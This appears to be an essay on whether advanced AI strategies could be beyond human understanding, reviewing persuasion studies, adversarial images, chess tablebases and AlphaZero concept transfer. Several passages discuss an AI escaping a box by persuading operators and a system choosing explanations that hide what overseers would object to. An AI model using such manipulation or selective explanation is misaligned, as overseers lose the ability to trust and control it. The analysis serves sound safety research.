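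This comes close to an influence that informed people would not expect. In earlier work, such as Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), the changes to the images were obvious enough for one viewer to guess how another would answer. With the most subtly altered omelette images, a vision scientist would have had almost nothing to base a guess on, but the networks correctly predicted which way people's answers would shift.

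Dujmović and colleagues dispute that people and networks respond alike. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), they found that people agreed only weakly with networks, and that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and possible answers. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid much of this problem because both copies come from one photo and which copy people prefer changes with the question.

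The effect seems real but tiny, and it showed up when people had no better reason to choose. When people had to name what was in a picture, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. They also made their choices while looking at the pictures, so nobody knows whether the bias lasts after the picture is gone. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility of making a face look more trustworthy, but did not test it.

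### Pictures that drive neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, targeted neurons in monkeys' V4, an area partway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They first showed the same pictures to the monkeys and to an artificial network, and matched between 5 and 40 neurons at a time to parts of the network that responded similarly. They then used the network to design pictures that should make a chosen neuron fire more than any natural picture would.

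The designed pictures, which don't look like natural objects, made the chosen neurons about 40% more active on average than natural pictures did, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. For most of the neurons tested, the researchers could also excite the chosen neuron with little effect on its neighbours. Without the network's predictions, an expert could hardly have told from one of these pictures which neuron it would excite. The network was hard to interpret too, but DiCarlo pointed out that it was useful "whether you understand how the model works or not".

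The experiment supports one step in Yudkowsky's argument, since a system with a good enough model of part of a brain can find inputs whose effects people wouldn't have foreseen. But this is far from controlling anyone. V4 handles an intermediate stage of vision, and the researchers measured the activity of neurons, not changes in the monkeys' behaviour. They also needed recordings from the neurons they wanted to control, which a chatbot doesn't have. The network's predictions were nearly 90% accurate for natural pictures but only about 54% accurate for the new pictures designed to control the neurons.

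### Persuasion by conversation

AI systems communicate with their overseers mostly in words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, talked by text with a model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

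The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points compared with people who had no such conversation, while models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved them by 8.3. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than either. Information about the listener added less than half a point on average, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that another team found a significant benefit from tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles.

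Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured changes of opinion, with these results:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
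|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI as a coach | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to supply information | About 13 |

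The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity gave 7 pence more than the neutral group.

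Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 research, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. In the 2026 research, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

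These results are superhuman, at least in text conversations with strangers. They support item 36 only if people wouldn't have expected the AI's method to work, and most of the evidence suggests the method was ordinary.

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead in persuasion disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for that number, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. False claims were associated with persuasion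 about as strongly as true ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

The coaching was similar to showing people an AI's strategy in advance. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They could see what the AI was doing but could not do it as fast. The coaching helped them make 54% more claims per conversation, but this was only 1.6 more claims, and their one-point gain in persuasiveness could have been chance.

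The slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. If it also had a hidden technique, it should have won.

Hackenburg and colleagues had anticipated the result in their 2025 paper, which suggested that AI could out-persuade elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. Informed observers knew the strategy and thought it might well work, so this is superhuman performance by means people can understand, much like a calculator's performance at arithmetic.

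This evidence has gaps. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages would also weaken any other technique that takes a lot of words. The researchers don't know why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits the listener, or the length of the list may make the case look strong. The researchers also told the models to argue with information, so the comparison with debaters is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could choose its own method.

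In one part of the 2025 research, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a listener's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the separate model chose the one it predicted would persuade most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, while the number of claims rose by only 1.15 per conversation. Elsewhere in the same research, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the additional claims explain about 0.35 points of the gain, and the other 2 points or so come from something else.

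That 0.3 is an average across different instructions and may be too low here. The rest of the gain could also come from better-chosen facts or a better tone. Ordinary models wrote all of the candidate replies, so the selection was unlikely to yield anything very strange. Still, this is the best place in the persuasion research to look for a method that people wouldn't recognise, because the replies were selected for whatever worked.

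The cause is also less clear for donations. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but listeners rated it above the canvassers on all seven kinds of appeal, including emotional ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. All seven are familiar fundraising methods, so the results give no evidence that the AI used a method people could not understand.

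### More capable systems

The influences found so far that people would not have expected are tiny, and the large ones work in ways that people can follow. Yudkowsky's claim requires an influence that is both large and unexpected. The picture experiments make such an influence more plausible, but the persuasion experiments add very little support.

We can infer little from this about a far more capable system. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, but that estimate extends the trend for familiar methods, so we can't use it to judge whether undiscovered methods exist. They also mention theories that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded. If those theories are right, even a very intelligent system might gain little.

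Much probably depends on how many trials a system gets. The altered pictures came from networks trained on large collections of labelled images, and the monkey experiment needed recordings from the brain. Conversation gives a system far more opportunities to learn what moves people, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. A boxed system with one operator has far fewer chances to experiment and would have to rely on what it had already learned about other people. In item 10 of the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says that a system much smarter than people could probably escape if it could merely "produce outputs that humans look at", especially after training on huge amounts of internet text, but he gives no experimental evidence.

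However, his conclusion about boxing does not depend on it. Fraudsters use ordinary lies to talk guards and bank clerks into breaking the rules, and an AI system could do the same. An operator who expects this, and who can wait a day and consult colleagues, is harder to persuade than a stranger chatting about politics. Limiting how much and how quickly a system can write should also help, since such limits removed the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. But they might do nothing against a method that people don't recognise, because it might need only one picture or a short message.

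## Strategies whose reasons are too long to follow

A chess champion knows every rule of the game, but a perfect move can still look like a blunder to him because the calculation behind it is too long for anyone to follow. Counting such moves as strongly uncontainable stretches the original definition, since Yudkowsky's householder did not know the relevant laws of nature. The champion is missing only the result of a computation, and the background facts K that would change his mind all follow from things he already knows.

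This makes little difference to an overseer who has to decide before they could finish the computation. Chess also provides unusually clear evidence, because in some positions a computer can prove whether a strategy works.

### How a computer plays an ending perfectly

An endgame tablebase is a database of every possible position with a given small set of pieces on the board. For each position, it records who wins with perfect play and how many moves the win takes. Computers build these tables by working backwards from checkmate.

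In the endgame with White's king and queen against Black's lone king, the program only has to consider the black king on ten squares, because the board is symmetrical. It combines these with at most 60 squares for the white king and 62 for the queen, which makes 37,200 arrangements, a few hundred of them illegal or redundant. It considers each arrangement twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move.

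First the program marks every position in which Black is already checkmated. Then it marks the positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move. Next it looks for positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a position it has already marked as won for White, and marks those as lost for Black. It carries on like this, one half-move further from mate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark. All the remaining positions are draws. If D(p) is the number of half-moves from a won position p to mate, then D(p) is 0 at checkmate, and otherwise

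D(p) = 1 + min D(q) if White is to move,
D(p) = 1 + max D(q) if Black is to move,

where q runs over the won positions that one move can reach. White plays perfectly by always moving to the position with the lowest number, and Black by moving to the highest.

The moves are perfect only because the program has checked every reply. It never uses an idea such as a threat or a weak square. You can check the replies in a mate in two yourself in a few seconds. But if Black has four possible replies at each turn, a win that takes 66 moves branches into about 5 × 10³⁹ lines of play. Many of those lines reach the same positions, so the table is far smaller, but with five pieces it still holds about a hundred million positions. Looking at one every second would take you about three years, and you still couldn't explain to anyone why a particular move was right.

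### Masters against the table

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a table of about four million positions for king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, and chess masters could ordinarily count on beating any human opponent with the queen. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that at a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against his program. They tried many times and couldn't win, although every position they faced was a winning one.

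Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, since the rook seems to need the king's protection. The program separated them repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind its defence, but Thompson could not explain it, and the only reason available for a move was that it was in the program's table.

This fits the pattern of strong uncontainability fairly well. Let G be "the rook holds out against a master". If either man had been shown the program's moves in advance, he would presumably have given G a low probability, because the moves broke a rule he trusted. The domain is not rich, since a 1970s computer could search all of it. So an observer without a computer can face a strongly uncontainable opponent even in a small, closed domain whose rules he knows completely.

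People can catch up to some extent. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also played against Thompson's table, and failed to win his first game within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, came back a few weeks later and won on the fiftieth move.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a knight against two bishops, in which the black king and knight huddle together near a corner. For more than 130 years, players took it as settled that Black could draw this way. In 1983 Thompson computed this five-piece ending and found that the bishops win in general, even against this defence. White can need 66 moves to capture the knight and 78 to give mate. Experts also thought that queen and bishop against two rooks was a draw until tablebases showed a win for the queen and bishop, which spoiled nearly all the chess problems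 based on that ending.

The discovery was awkward for the world chess federation, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 the federation allowed 75 moves for two bishops against a knight and for several other endings. As the tables grew, researchers found wins far longer than that, and in 1992 the federation dropped the exceptions and returned to 50 moves for all endings.

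John Roycroft, a British expert on chess endings, studied Thompson's database to learn how to win with the bishops, but did not fully master the ending even though he could copy perfect play from the database. Computer scientists of the time called subjects like this "ultra-complex domains", meaning that experts have no effective concepts for them and can't construct any.

With more pieces, the wins get longer and harder to understand. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with six pieces in which White, with a rook and knight against two knights, needs 243 moves to force a winning capture and 262 to force mate. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. Nobody has finished the tables for eight pieces, but in 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which the win takes 584 moves just to reach the decisive capture or promotion. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé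 played through some of Stiller's wins and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, thought that chess endings were an early sign of a general problem. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982), he wrote that people should want a learning program to be intelligible, as well as to produce accurate and plentiful information with few resources. He called the range of programs that people can both understand and use the "human window".

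The clearest account of it is in van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. They compare four ways to program the ending with queen against rook, all of which play correctly:

| How the program plays | Can a person see why it is right? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| It searches from the rules of chess to the end of the game | Yes | No, there are too many moves to keep in mind |
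| It pursues a series of smaller goals, such as driving the king to the edge, with a short search for each | Yes | Yes |
| It matches types of position to moves | Yes, if people recognise the types | Yes |
| It looks up each position in a table | No | Yes, as with a telephone directory |

The two middle programs fall inside the window. They also use resources well, whereas the first program needs an enormous amount of calculation and the last an enormous amount of memory. Van Emden and Vellino argue that if computers of every size were for sale, the cheapest one able to play this ending would run something close to a middle program, so ideas that people can follow would save money. But their own example shows that the incentive to economise is weak, because even the cheapest real computer has room for the whole table. They also don't show that the most economical program for a harder task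 would use ideas that *people* recognise.

Michie was concerned more with supervision than with chess. Van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples, from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s. A hot-strip mill passes a steel slab through a series of rollers, each turning faster than the one before, and a small error in the speeds can stop the whole line at great expense. The company had accurate mathematical models of the process and put a computer in charge. When the results still fell short, it kept the human operators as supervisors who could override the computer. They couldn't make sense of what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was doing better than they could have, and once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when it went wrong.

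Michie and Johnston expected much worse. They imagined huge tables of situations and actions running factories, air traffic and missile defences, while supervisors saw the equivalent of a king parted from its rook and couldn't tell whether it was brilliance or a fault. They had "little doubt" that unless designers changed course, the machines of the 1990s would become unusable. This prediction was wrong. Designers kept building systems that nobody fully understood, and people kept using them. The steel mill's operators kept using their system too, which suggests that continued use isn't entirely good news.

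They also saw a more hopeful possibility, that a chemist who gets correct but unexplained answers from a table may feel goaded into working out a theory that explains them.

### Chips and detectors

Engineers now have devices that put them in the chemist's position. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described a way to design the metal structures that guide radio signals on a chip. An engineer normally starts with a few standard shapes and adjusts their dimensions. Karahan and colleagues instead let each small square of the surface be either metal or empty, which allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns even on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They trained a neural network to predict how a given pattern would affect a signal, so that a search program could try patterns quickly enough to produce a design within minutes. The designs look random. Sengupta, whose group is at Princeton, has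 said that people can't really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional designs.

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used a search program to design gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. The program could arrange and adjust the optical parts in ways that no person would have tried, within realistic limits on the equipment. The best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human design would, which means seeing up to about 3.7 times as far. These figures come from simulations, as nobody has built the detectors.

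Adhikari said the first designs looked like an alien mess, with no sense of symmetry. The team took months to understand one of them, which sends the light around an extra ring several kilometres long before measuring it. The ring reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had put into practice. Adhikari, who has spent his career on these detectors, said he would have called the design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. This is close to a direct report of a low P_O(G | s) from one of the best-qualified observers. The team published 50 of the designs and has explained only some of them.

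In both cases the experts could simulate the designs, which didn't work for Thompson's evolved circuit. An expert who would have rejected the drawing could run the simulation and find that the device should work, even if he couldn't tell why.

### Are some decisions impossible to explain?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy makes two claims about the decisions of future AI systems. The first, *unexplainability*, is that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

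His example is a neural network that looks at 100 facts about a mortgage applicant and approves or rejects the loan. A full account would list all 100 facts and every weight in the network, and it would be useless to the applicant. A short account might mention only income and debts, but it would be inaccurate, because the decision also depended on the other 98 facts and might have been different without them. You could turn the network into a gigantic list of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

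Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. An explanation is only useful if it is shorter than the whole system, so he treats explaining a decision as a kind of lossless compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. No method can shorten even one in 1,000 by more than ten bits. He concludes that some decisions cannot be explained. A system could make only decisions it can explain, but then it would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

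The counting is correct, but it applies to strings in general, most of which are random noise. A network that can distinguish good borrowers from bad ones has learned regularities, which make compression possible. Compressibility is also the wrong test of whether people can follow a strategy's reasons. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that a program that plays all of chess perfectly, given unlimited time, needs only about 10,000 bytes of code. A tablebase can therefore be compressed into the rules of chess plus a short search procedure, but Berliner and Day still can't learn from it why the king should leave the rook.

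Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado drew this distinction in 1998, in work that Yampolskiy quotes. They call a string k-incomprehensible, where a high k means that a good explanation of it is hard to find. This differs from the length of the string's shortest description, which measures how much information it contains, and from the time it takes to compute. Once k is fixed, a program can check whether a given string is comprehensible at that level. This measure fits the tablebase better than description length does, because the tablebase's shortest description is easy to write down but explains nothing.

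Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But when a program reaches a decision, there is always a finite record of its steps, which proves that it had to decide as it did. Gödel's theorem could at most prevent a proof that the decision was *right*. The more serious obstacle, which Yampolskiy mentions in passing, is that the record may be too long for anyone to survey. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing a forced mate in 12 moves. It could justify the first move of a 262-move win in the same way, but nobody would understand the move any better.

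### Explanations that leave things out

Both of Yampolskiy's claims depend on the figure of 100%, which ordinary explanations don't come near. The earlier account of the air conditioner used four facts and left out the paths of the molecules, about 8 × 10²¹ in each gram of R-410A. No explanation of an air conditioner has ever met Yampolskiy's standard, but this one is still good because it lets you work out what would happen if the compressor broke or the street got hotter.

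*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) starts from the same tension between short and accurate explanations but reaches a milder conclusion. Many systems are too complex to understand without approximation, so the problem is to choose which details to leave out. Weld and Bansal propose that a model is intelligible to the extent that a person can predict how a change in its input would change its output. A person can meet this standard partly and get closer to it by asking further questions.

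One of his examples shows how useful a partial explanation can be. A model that predicted whether patients would die of pneumonia displayed the effect of each factor as a separate graph. The graphs showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, which doctors knew was backwards. Asthma patients had probably received prompt and aggressive treatment, so the model would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not. The model did well on test data, but the graphs exposed this fault without anyone having to understand the model completely.

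However, leaving things out can mislead people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that income and debts alone would give the same decision as the mortgage network for 97 of 100 applicants. An explanation based on just those two factors would be useful to the bank's managers, but it would mislead the other three applicants and could hide a bias that affects only them. Weld also reports evidence that people prefer simple explanations even when those are less likely to be true, and that merely hearing an explanation for something makes people more inclined to believe it. A system that chose its explanations to win approval could leave out whatever its overseers would object to.

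A strict standard therefore makes some sense when the system may be working against its overseers and one mistake would be catastrophic. Yampolskiy has that situation in mind, and he says in *On Controllability of AI* that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. This is a reason to want complete explanations, but it doesn't show that partial ones are worthless. An overseer can reject a plan because of one bad feature without understanding the rest, as the doctors could with the asthma graph.

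### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, has proposed a conjecture that would count against Yampolskiy's claims. Eric Neyman set it out in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It builds on a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

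To make this precise, Neyman considers circuits that turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them as if at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so you would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit has this property, something about its structure is presumably responsible.

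According to the conjecture, a reasonably fast program can check whether somebody has found the reason. For every circuit with the property, the checker accepts some explanation that is not vastly longer than the circuit's description. For at least 99% of random circuits, it accepts no text at all. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, since the checker is allowed to be wrong about a few circuits. Neyman leaves this room for error because most computer scientists doubt that short proofs always exist for such statements.

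If the conjecture is true, striking behaviour in a neural network should have an explanation that a machine can check. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even if it is true, the explanation could be far too long for a human overseer to follow. "Not vastly longer" allows the length to grow as, say, the square of the circuit's size, which for a network with a billion parts means 10¹⁸ steps. At best, a computer could manage an explanation of that length. The explanation could also be extremely hard to find, since the conjecture is only that one exists.

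It does not cover smaller coincidences, which a search can find simply by trying enough candidates. There are more than 400 trillion chess positions with seven pieces, and one of them has to have the longest win. The full calculation may be the only reason that win takes 549 moves rather than 400. Similarly, a program that tests a million plans can be expected to find one that works by a one-in-a-million fluke. An overseer should therefore want to know how many candidates the system tried. If a plan's success is far too unlikely to be explained by the size of the search, there is probably a reason worth looking for. Otherwise, the overseer may be able to judge the plan only by testing it.

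## Strategies built on concepts people lack

Length is the only thing that stops a chess master from following a 262-move win. But even a short explanation can fail if it relies on a concept the listener lacks.

Suppose the visitor tells the householder that the liquid boils indoors because its pressure is low there. This explanation is short and true, but the householder doesn't think of pressure as something a fluid has at every point, even when nothing is visibly pushing on it. He may take the word to mean the weight of the lid, and conclude that the cabinet would stop working if somebody sat on it. When a listener lacks a concept, you have to build it from definitions or examples before you can explain facts that depend on it. Pressure is fairly easy to teach, and an afternoon with a pump and a pig's bladder would probably be enough.

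A concept here is a way of sorting situations that helps with some task. People have words for many of their concepts, but a neural network sorts situations by patterns in thousands of internal numbers, and people may have no words for any of those patterns. The background facts K may then contain a term that means nothing to the observer, so P_O(G | s, K) stays low until somebody teaches him the term. If nobody could ever teach it to him, the strategy is conceptually closed.

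### Men's and women's retinas

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The same photographs contain information about the patient's sex. But eye doctors who try to tell men's retinas from women's do no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025).

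In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of their retina. Its AUC was 0.97, which means that it would rank a random pair of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, correctly 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network also estimated people's ages with an average error of 3.26 years (*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, 2026). If someone had proposed in 2017 to sort patients by sex from their retinas, an eye doctor would presumably have expected the plan to fail, even given an exact description of the camera and the network.

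Two years later, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Two groups then partly replicated it. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its AUC was 0.93, and it labelled 86.5% of photographs correctly, but only 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024). In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80. The networks are clearly detecting a real signal, though they do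 less well on ordinary patients than the first figure suggests.

Researchers have tried two ways to find out what the networks use. One is to make a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most affect the network's answer. For Korot's network, an important part was the area around the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. For Munk's, it was the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map shows only where the useful information is, not what it is, so a doctor examining the fovea still doesn't know what to look for.

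The other way is to start from features doctors already know how to measure, such as the paths of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the area around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple statistical model using these measurements predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas were greener and bluer on average, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

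None of that requires a new concept. Doctors know what an oval is, and they had little reason to compare men's optic discs with women's because the patient's sex was already on file. The measurements don't seem to account for everything, since the best networks score well above 0.779, although the comparison is rough because the groups of patients differed. The 2026 paper still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive. They may be other ordinary features that nobody has measured yet, or hundreds of weak clues that are strong in combination. The doctors would be missing a concept only if the features were patterns that people have no way of describing.

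It is also unclear whether doctors could learn to see the difference. The AUC of 0.779 came from a formula applied to measurements, whereas a doctor would have to judge the same features by eye and combine them mentally. Research on chick sexing is encouraging. Professionals take a long time to learn to tell male chicks from female ones, and the skill was thought to be very hard to put into words. But Biederman and Shiffrar showed in 1987 that brief instructions about the shape of one small structure brought beginners from slightly above chance to about expert level on a set of 18 pictures. Somebody had to find that structure first, however, and nobody has yet found a single clue in the retina that accounts for most of the difference.

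### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to directly teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers wanted to find ideas in the network that even the best human players don't have.

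When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present in the position. The method assumes that the network stores concepts in a simple additive way, so it would miss any stored differently.

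To find concepts without starting from human ideas, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rejected. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the activations after t moves of the rejected one. They then looked for the v with the smallest weights for which

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. (A list of zeros would also satisfy it, but would not identify a concept.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has three activations: 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line, and 2, 1 and 4 on the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 pass the original test, since they give a total of 5 against 1, and the concept is whatever raises the second activation. One of the layers they studied has 16,384 activations, and they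 tested each set of weights v against several rejected lines to reduce the chance of a meaningless match.

They chose two late layers because AlphaZero's games varied there in more independent ways than grandmasters' games did, with 8,269 ways against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Those positions probably involve ideas that the program learned last.

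This produced many candidate concepts, some already known to people and some that applied to only a single position. The researchers kept the ones they could teach to another AI system. For each candidate, they collected positions that illustrated it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to copy the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If a concept is useful, training on its positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

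The researchers then filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining v from patterns found in human games, and separately from patterns found in AlphaZero's games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original ones.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles of some kind, then took part in the experiment. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers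 never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

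In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero put it further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time drew the pawn forward, which weakened the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is 9 points of material for 6. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square.

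### What the grandmasters learned

The gain was probably not all luck. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept is treated as one observation, the standard error would be at least 0.3, given how many concepts improved, stayed the same and got worse. The improvement would still be more than twice the standard error.

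It is harder to say what caused the players' improvement. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. They could have tested it by giving other grandmasters solutions from random AlphaZero games, as they did with the AI students. They call the experiment, which had only four players, a proof of concept.

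It is also debatable whether the players learned new concepts or new uses for old ones. Chasing an opponent's pieces to weaken their position is a familiar idea, as is giving up a queen, and Schut and colleagues say that the novelty lay in how the ideas were combined. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero formed its own connections. But they also point out that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like an old one, because the words come from old concepts. This may be why the players could learn from examples without anyone finding a good name for what they were learning.

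The experiment shows that the best human players can learn some of the knowledge that seems unique to AlphaZero. It can't show that they could learn all of it, because before showing concepts to the grandmasters, the researchers discarded any they couldn't teach to another AI system, including any that only AlphaZero could learn. The 97.6% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, since it also includes candidates that were meaningless or that earlier versions of the program already knew.

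### How alien will machine concepts be?

Yudkowsky expects the concepts of advanced AI systems to have very little in common with ours. In item 33 of his list on MIRI's website, he calls such a system "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thinks that even if people could read the huge tables of numbers inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they would very likely find nothing that translates well into human thinking. If he is right, better tools for looking inside a network won't be enough to make its plans understandable.

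Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is very unclear and that Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident". AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, which gives them constant feedback on whether they have understood a person's reasoning. They may also build most of their scientific knowledge by forming and testing hypotheses in a way people would recognise, even if their minds are quite different. Because they are fast and cheap to run, they could transform the world well before they understand much of it better than people do.

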